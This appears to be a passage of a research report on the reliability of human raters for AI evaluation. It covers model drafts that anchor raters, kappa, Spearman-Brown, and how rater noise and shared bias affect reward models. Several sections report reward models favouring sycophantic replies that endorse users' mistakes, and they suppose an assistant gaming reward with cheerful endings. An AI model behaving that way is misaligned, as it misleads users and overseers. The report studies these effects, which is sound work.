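| Four that it highlighted in one language | 21% | 52% |
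| Three that it highlighted in neither | 39% | 36% |

One of the three unmarked errors was text that was not in the original. All six translators without highlights corrected it, but only three of the six with highlights did. These numbers are too small to show that highlights made people overlook the error, but a project should look for this kind of miss.

Zouhar and colleagues found no such harm. They planted errors and deliberately left them out of GPT-4's marks, and translators found 71% of them with the marks and 56% without. However, the planted errors were strings of nonsense, such as a sentence about a meeting that ends in "squirrels are never". Anyone still reading would notice these much more easily than a wrong date.

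In the same study, however, translators gave the intact version a higher overall score than the damaged one in only 76% of cases with the aid, compared with 86% without it. GPT-4's marks may have lowered scores for the intact versions, which averaged 75.8 out of 100 with the aid and 79.5 without.

Raters can also accept false error marks. Riley and colleagues placed such marks on words that three translators had all left unmarked. The translators who reviewed these marks kept 12.8% of them unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. One person kept 78.8%, so an average can look acceptable even when one rater barely checks the suggestions.

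Most translators in that study were willing to overrule the model. They deleted or changed about half of its real marks and added nearly two new ones for each mark it supplied. Their results also agreed better with those of translators who had revised marks made by people. This suggests the model's marks improved their work, but the comparison was not fully independent. The same three translators revised both kinds of marks on each document, so some of the comparison group had also worked from a model's marks on the same text.

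When translators reviewed their own annotations without a model's help, they marked 30% more errors for Chinese to English and 41% more for English to German. A project with enough time may therefore get some of the benefit of a model's help by having raters review their own work.

### Showing evidence or giving a verdict

A fact-checking experiment suggests that raters do better when a model gives them evidence without a conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant had already searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and reached a verdict. Ten groups of workers saw different parts of this material or none of it.

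The main results cover 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. Its verdicts were right for only about 60% of them. Workers without help were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. The quotations raised accuracy when the assistant's hidden verdict was correct and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong.

When workers also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they were right 86% of the time if the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than workers without help if it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy was not significantly better than without help. The extra errors came from following the assistant's wrong verdicts, which researchers call over-reliance.

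The benefit of the quotations also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided workers' accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer helped, and workers who saw the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, were less accurate than those without help. An aid that helps new raters should therefore be tested again once those raters have experience.

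For a conversation, the equivalent of a quotation would be to show the rater the user's request for quantities in grams next to a recipe that calls for two cups of flour. The rater would still decide whether the recipe violates the request. Choosing passages to show is harder for qualities such as empathy, because no single passage is enough to judge them.

Themes in a discussion are also partly a matter of interpretation, and Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions strongly influenced which themes workers chose. Workers who saw suggestions generally felt more confident and reported understanding the task better, but they failed basic comprehension checks about as often as everyone else.

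The suggestions also made the model look better than it was. When Schroeder and colleagues scored the model against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions, it did significantly better than against labels from raters who had not. A project that uses human ratings to check an automated judge should therefore never show raters that judge's verdicts before they rate.

### Drafts for the records of AI agents

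Researchers who study AI agents often rely on machine-made drafts because the records are so long. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents in *SearchAuditor*. The records averaged 65,100 tokens, so reading them all in full would have taken each of the four annotators over 1,000 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 first read each record along with the correct answer, and proposed a few places where the run might have gone wrong, with a reason and an error type for each. An annotator then confirmed, changed or rejected these proposals and chose the step that had caused the failure.

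Only one annotator labelled each record, so Liang and colleagues could not measure how often two people would choose the same step, with or without the draft. An annotator who looked mainly at the proposed places could also have missed an earlier error elsewhere.

The researchers chose a drafting model that was not among the three they later tested on these labels. But one of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, is a later model from the drafting model's family. If the two models tend to mark the same kinds of step as at fault, any influence of the draft on the labels would favour Opus 4.8.

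Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured agreement in *Failure as a Process*, a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs with more than 63,000 steps in total. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two people then independently reviewed the complete record and the draft for each of the 1,184 failed runs. They labelled, among other things, the decisive error and the point after which the agent never recovered.

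Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels, which is high for such a difficult task. Annotators of *TRAJERRBENCH*, who also saw model suggestions, reached similar levels on shorter runs. Students working on *LongRCA Bench* had machine-written summaries but chose the same step only 40% of the time. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the agreement came from the drafts.

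### Agreement that comes from the draft

Two people who review the same draft do not give fully independent judgments, even if they never speak. Suppose two raters answer a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common. Each is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A model's draft is also right 75% of the time. The table shows what happens if each rater copies the draft for a random share of the transcripts and judges the rest without it.

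| Share copied by each rater | Accuracy of each rater | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 75% | 76% | 0.52 |
| 80% | 75% | 86.5% | 0.73 |
| All | 75% | 100% | 1.00 |

Kappa rises from 0.25 to 1 although neither rater becomes more accurate. With a worse draft, agreement can rise while accuracy falls. If the draft is right 60% of the time and each rater copies it for 80% of the transcripts, their accuracy drops to 63%, but kappa still rises to about 0.68.

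A draft can also raise agreement for a good reason, by leading two careful people to a real error that both would have missed. Kappa does not show whether agreement rose for a good reason or a bad one. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, the correlation between raters rose from 0.33 to 0.67 for scores calculated from the error marks, which the researchers attribute to the marks that GPT-4 had filled in. For overall scores that the translators assigned directly, it rose less, from 0.38 to 0.53. Those scores were not independent of the draft either, because the translators saw the same marks before scoring.

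### Keeping human judgment independent

The most direct way to check whether a draft influences raters is to have other people label a random sample of the transcripts without any aid. If aided raters match the draft much more often than unaided raters do, the draft is influencing their answers. A third person can then examine the differences to see whether the draft mostly corrects mistakes or introduces them. The unaided raters may also find errors that both the draft and the aided raters missed.

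Another option is to show the draft only after the rater has given a first answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts in several languages reveal about their speakers, used this method to prevent raters from anchoring on the model's answer. The model was still useful as a second reader, correctly linking the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" to a vegetarian speaker, which human annotators had at first overlooked. However, raters must read everything before they get any help, so this method improves accuracy more than it saves time.

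Projects can also plant errors that the aid leaves unmarked and add false marks to correct passages. They need both, because a rater who rejects every false mark may still skip the unmarked text. They should check each rater's results separately, because raters can differ widely. Given ten false marks, a typical rater in Riley and colleagues' study would keep one or two, but the least careful would keep about eight.

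Finally, studies can require raters to support each label with evidence from the original transcript. Liang and colleagues told annotators to trace the wrong answer back through the record, then read forward to find the first harmful decision. Annotators could see the correct answer but were not allowed to use it to justify a label. When a draft already cites evidence, raters should find their own passage, because otherwise they may copy the citation. A well-chosen passage shows that an error occurred there, but it can't rule out an earlier one.

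Some of these checks are easier with software that records where each label came from, such as *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), a tool for labelling agents' records step by step. A model answers the same questions as the human annotator, and the tool records who gave each answer and never lets a model's suggestion replace a person's decision. It also calculates kappa between any two annotators, human or model, so a project could use it to compare aided and unaided labels.

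Huang and colleagues report that two models gave the same label for 91% of 22 answers, but they did not test whether the tool makes people more accurate. The model answers before the annotator does, so getting independent judgments would require hiding the model's answers until the annotator has finished.

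## Can more raters, or different ones, correct the errors?

Extra raters help with errors that differ from person to person, such as a lapse of attention, but not with an error that most raters make. In that case, they can make the wrong answer look more certain.

### How many raters does a score need?

Averaging works because the random parts of different people's ratings partly cancel out. If T is the variance between transcripts and N is the variance due to raters and chance, one rating has a reliability of T / (T + N), and the average of k ratings has a reliability of T / (T + N/k). Written in terms of r, the reliability of a single rating, this is the Spearman-Brown formula, which the comparison of narrow questions with overall scores also used:

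reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the film conversations that Müller and colleagues studied, r was 0.30 for accuracy and 0.12 for humanness.

| Raters per transcript | Accuracy (r = 0.30) | Humanness (r = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

A reliability of 0.80 therefore takes about 10 raters for accuracy and 30 for humanness. A reliability of 0.90 takes 21 and 66.

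According to the formula, more raters can compensate for even a very weak signal, because the reliability of the average approaches 1 as raters are added whenever r is above zero. Müller and colleagues write that they can't. In practice, money and time limit the number of raters. Müller and colleagues paid £3.75 for a batch of ten short conversations, so 30 ratings of one conversation would cost about £11. Ten people would need about 34 hours in total to read an agent's record of 65,000 tokens.

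Many raters per transcript are worth paying for when a project has to judge individual transcripts. A project that only wants a system's average score should usually have people rate more transcripts instead. Suppose a project can afford 1,000 ratings, with a standard deviation of 1 point and a single-rater reliability of 0.30. The standard error of the average is about 0.03 points if 1,000 transcripts get one rating each, and about 0.06 points if 100 transcripts get ten ratings each.

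*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found a similar advantage in three collections of dialogue labelled for emotion. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. A project still needs two or more ratings on some transcripts to measure agreement.

### Estimating errors from agreement

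When raters choose between two conversations, their agreement gives a rough idea of how often they are wrong. Suppose one conversation in each pair really is better, and each rater independently picks the worse one with probability e. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

probability of agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If two raters err independently, each with probability e, and agree on 70% of pairs, then e is about 0.18. The majority vote of three such raters is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, or about 0.09. With five raters, the probability falls to about 0.05.

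But raters who pick the worse conversation 82% of the time would also agree on 70% of pairs, which is the equation's second solution. Ruling this out requires testing raters on pairs where the better conversation is already known.

The estimate also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Agreement would also be 70% if all raters got the same 40% of pairs right and guessed on the other 60% because they couldn't see the difference. Each rater would then be wrong on 30% of all pairs, and a majority vote of three or thirty-one raters would have the same error rate. Checking how often three raters are unanimous can't distinguish this case from one where all pairs are equally hard, because the rate is 55% in both.

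### When raters share a bias

Now suppose that in some pairs the worse conversation has a friendlier ending, and each rater has a 60% chance of preferring that conversation. The table shows how often the majority is wrong.

| Number of raters | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with a misleading ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 60% |
| 3 | 9% | 65% |
| 5 | 5% | 68% |
| 11 | 1% | 75% |

If a fifth of all pairs have a misleading ending, the overall error rate falls from 27% with one rater to 16% with eleven, but nearly all the remaining errors favour friendly endings.

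A shared bias can raise the measured reliability of scores. Suppose transcript quality has a variance of 1 and rating noise has a variance of 2, so a single rating has a reliability of 0.33. If half the transcripts end in a friendly way that is unrelated to their quality, and every rater adds a point for it, reliability rises to 0.38. The formula counts the extra point as a difference between transcripts because all raters add it to the same ones.

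Working conditions might also produce a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. In one calculation, a fifth of the labels come from raters in this state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose such replies. This shifts the overall preference toward these replies by 3 points, however many labels the project collects.

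Extra raters can also add less information when they work under shared conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. They chose these values for illustration, and nobody has shown that strain affects preference labels in this way. If it does, the Spearman-Brown formula, which assumes independent errors, could greatly overstate the benefit of a large workforce.

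### How random errors affect a reward model

Many reward models assume that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other. If a share p of people prefer reply A, the difference is ln(p / (1 − p)). A reply that 80% of people prefer therefore scores 1.39 higher than its rival. If random mistakes reverse 20% of the labels, only 68% of them favour A, and the difference shrinks to 0.75. A still scores higher, and more data will make the estimate more precise.

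Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a fair amount of random error. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels at random in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between chatbot replies. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for chosen and rejected replies. A larger model's gap halved at 33%.

The usual accuracy check barely showed the damage. With 10% of labels reversed, the share of pairs that the small model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels reversed, they contained no information, and picking the best of up to 64 replies with the reward model worked no better than picking at random. The model's own scores for the selected replies still rose as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

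In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Their reward model's accuracy on a standard test fell from 84% to 80% with a quarter of the labels replaced, and to 76% with half replaced. The labels had seven levels, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, so a random label favors the wrong reply only three times in seven. Replacing half of the labels therefore reverses about 21% of the preferences.

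Afsharrad and colleagues also tested moving labels one level up or down, which they call systematic shift. Accuracy stayed at about 85% even when they moved every label. But each label was equally likely to move in either direction, so the shifts largely cancelled out, and the result does not show that reward models can withstand a shared bias.

Real mistakes are probably less evenly spread than in these experiments. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy and says that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Some of the labels it counts as noise may be legitimate minority preferences.

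Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, but raters who find a pair difficult are more likely to guess, which would weaken the signal without teaching the model the opposite preference.

### How a shared bias affects training

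A small shared bias can have a large effect on the finished system. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, raters prefer a comforting reply 53% of the time when they should prefer it 50% of the time, which gives that reply a reward advantage of 0.12. Training favours replies with higher rewards but penalises the system for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, two replies that were equally likely before training end up at about 77% and 23%.

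Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, demonstrated this amplification with a planted bias. They signed chatbot replies with first names and simulated 60 raters who tended to favour names associated with women. On average, a reply signed with such a name had about a 73% chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal one. They then trained language models directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. The models used these names about half the time before training and 96 to 97% of the time afterwards.

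Mixing raters with opposing biases did not prevent the problem. Twenty of the simulated raters were biased against names associated with Black people, but the other forty favoured them strongly enough to keep the average bias about the same. The trained models used these names 99% of the time. Recruiting people with different biases helps only if it brings the average bias closer to zero.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that raters' choices alone can show how their biases differ, but not the size of the bias they share. If every rater favours long replies, the data look the same whether length is a real merit or a bias. A trained model can reproduce what the raters have in common but not one rater's quirk, because it has no information about who will judge its reply.

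The proposed remedy includes an adjustable term for each rater's bias towards a feature that the developers name in advance. It removed 81 to 95% of the shift caused by the planted biases. Developers still have to suspect the right feature and decide how much of it they want.

That decision is harder with real raters. Ferrara and colleagues trained models on the choices of 227 people, and the models' answers became 68 to 96 tokens longer. Their method removed about half of this increase, but some of the extra length may have been useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a language model told to prefer longer replies matched about 57% of human choices in one public collection and 58% in another. It also describes how training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length.

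Raters may also reward agreement with the user too much. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement with the mistake more common on these questions and less common on the others.

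If raters give endings too much weight, a reward model trained on their whole-conversation ratings could learn to overweight endings by the same mechanism. An assistant could then earn a higher reward by closing with a cheerful summary, without solving any more problems. None of these experiments tested that bias, so its likely size is unknown.

### Participants and outside raters

A different group of raters might not share the first group's bias. But participants and outside raters may judge different things. In the spoken conversations collected by Ghazarian and colleagues, outside judgments of single replies matched outside raters' overall scores reasonably well, but not participants' own scores.

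Adding outside raters can't remove a difference of this kind. Suppose the shared view of outside raters has a correlation of 0.5 with participants' satisfaction. The ratings of one outside rater with a reliability of 0.30 would have a correlation of about 0.27 with satisfaction, and the average of ten such raters would reach 0.45. Adding more raters could not raise the correlation above 0.5. A project that wants to know whether users were satisfied should therefore ask some of them.

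Participants may be worse than outsiders at catching errors they share with the assistant. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that training makes an assistant agree more with users' mistakes when the people who write the questions also rate the answers. Someone who believes a false claim may ask about it and then reward the assistant for confirming it. A project could test this by having participants and outsiders rate the same replies to questions with a false premise.

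### Students, professionals and developers

Finch and colleagues compared four groups of raters on the ABC-Eval conversations, whose chatbots date from about 2020 to 2021. The groups were 46 students who had taken part, 8 outside students, 32 professional annotators and 3 chatbot developers. The table shows agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on overall quality, scored from 1 to 5. Cells where the row and column match show agreement within that group.

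| | Outside students | Professional annotators | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating students | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Outside students | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Professional annotators | | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Developers | | | 0.61 |

Professional annotators agreed with participating students almost as much as they agreed with one another. Much of the disagreement about single conversations therefore seems to come from differences between individuals rather than between groups. The high figure for developers is based on three people and only 25 conversations.

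The groups agreed much more closely when comparing whole chatbots. Finch and colleagues measured the gap between each pair of chatbots in standard deviations and compared these gaps across groups. For the 1-to-5 scores, the estimates from groups other than the developers rarely differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations on average. With about 100 conversations per chatbot, chance alone could produce differences of roughly this size. This agreement is reassuring when one chatbot is much better than another, but a difference of 0.2 could hide or reverse a small gap.

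Developers saw larger gaps between the chatbots than the other groups did. They may have been better at spotting faults, or these three people may just have used more extreme scores. Choices between two conversations varied more across groups than scores did. Finch and colleagues conclude that scores are more robust, but most groups made only about half as many choices as they gave scores, so chance may explain part of the difference.

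Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found a similar contrast between single items and systems for chatbot replies. Two experts and two crowd workers had judged each of 10,461 pairs of replies from six models. Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs, but they ranked the six models identically.

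Random mistakes alone could explain the 9.2%, so it does not prove that experts and crowd workers have different standards. If all four raters had the same standards, never chose a tie, and independently made mistakes 18% of the time, the two groups would choose opposite winners in 9.2% of unanimous cases. A better test would compare how often two experts choose opposite winners with how often an expert and a crowd worker do.

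The identical rankings are also weak evidence that the choice of raters doesn't matter. Replacing experts with crowd workers typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and most of the six models' win rates were further apart than that. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, at least one would change position 86% of the time.

The choice of raters also affects tests of automated judges. Three language models acting as judges agreed with the crowd majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. A claim that a judge matches people 80% of the time is therefore incomplete without a description of the raters.

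### Training raters

Training can correct a shared error if the people who design it know the right answer. To teach raters not to overvalue endings, a project could show them pairs of conversations in which one gives bad advice but ends with a friendly goodbye, and the other gives good advice but ends abruptly. It should then test them on new pairs and count mistakes separately for pairs with misleading endings. Measuring agreement alone is not enough, because agreement could also rise if the training taught everyone the same wrong rule.

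Lee and colleagues' study of rating instructions shows why the test needs new material. Four of the six pairs of researchers moved on to new replies after each discussion, and none reached the agreement threshold, a kappa of 0.7. The two pairs that kept rating the same replies did reach it, but their agreement fell when they first moved to new replies. Some of their earlier progress probably came from settling particular cases rather than learning a general rule.

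Passing a qualifying test did not guarantee later agreement either. Lee and colleagues selected crowd workers whose kappa with the researchers was above 0.7 on a trial task. When workers following one pair's instructions rated 400 replies, their agreement was only 0.37 for appropriateness, 0.19 for humanlikeness and 0.09 for information content.

Raters' standards can also change after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch this drift. If one person writes all the reference answers for those tasks, raters may learn that person's biases, so several people should write the answers independently and check them against facts where possible.

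Raters' explanations are a poor way to discover a bias. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot replies and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of those cases they didn't report the swap, and many wrote reasons that fitted the rejected reply. Some may have noticed and said nothing, but their explanations would still have misled a project. A rater who preferred a friendly ending may likewise give accuracy as the reason.

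Removing inconsistent raters can change the results as well as the amount of noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful content, and the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters who made purely random mistakes would have changed some close verdicts without pushing ratings in a particular direction, but they found that the inconsistency was directional. A project that filters raters should therefore report its results with and without the removed raters.

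### When to keep disagreement

When raters hold different values, a majority vote discards information that a developer may need. Suppose a user is grieving, and 60% of people prefer that the assistant reply gently while 40% prefer a direct reply. If a project keeps only the majority label, it loses the minority's view. If it trains one reward model on all the votes, the gentle reply gets a slightly higher reward, by 0.41, but the gap would be the same if every person were undecided and chose the gentle reply 60% of the time. A divided public and an undecided one call for different behaviour, because when people are divided, the assistant could ask the user which kind of reply they want.

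*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) keeps such differences by giving each rater a personal reward model. All raters share a small set of scoring functions, but each has their own weights for combining them. If there were only two functions, one for warmth and one for directness, a rater who weighted warmth at 0.8 and directness at 0.2 would favour the gentle reply, and a rater with the reverse weights would favour the direct one. Developers can then use the raters' models as a jury and see how the group divides before deciding how to combine its votes.

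Before treating a disagreement as a difference in values, a project should check that raters' answers are stable. It could show them the same pair again some weeks later with the order reversed. Raters who repeat their choices but still disagree with one another probably have different preferences, but if many change their minds, their first answers were closer to guesses. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether answers reflect real preferences before combining them.

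A jury of raters should not decide questions of fact, even when their disagreement is stable. If raters disagree about whether a hotel suits a wheelchair user, it is better to show them all the hotel's description and ask again.

Projects can make these distinctions only if they keep each person's ratings and record who gave them. Jha tried to include two more public collections in the comparison of experts and crowd workers but could use neither. One had a single rater per conversation, and the other published combined scores without identifying the raters.
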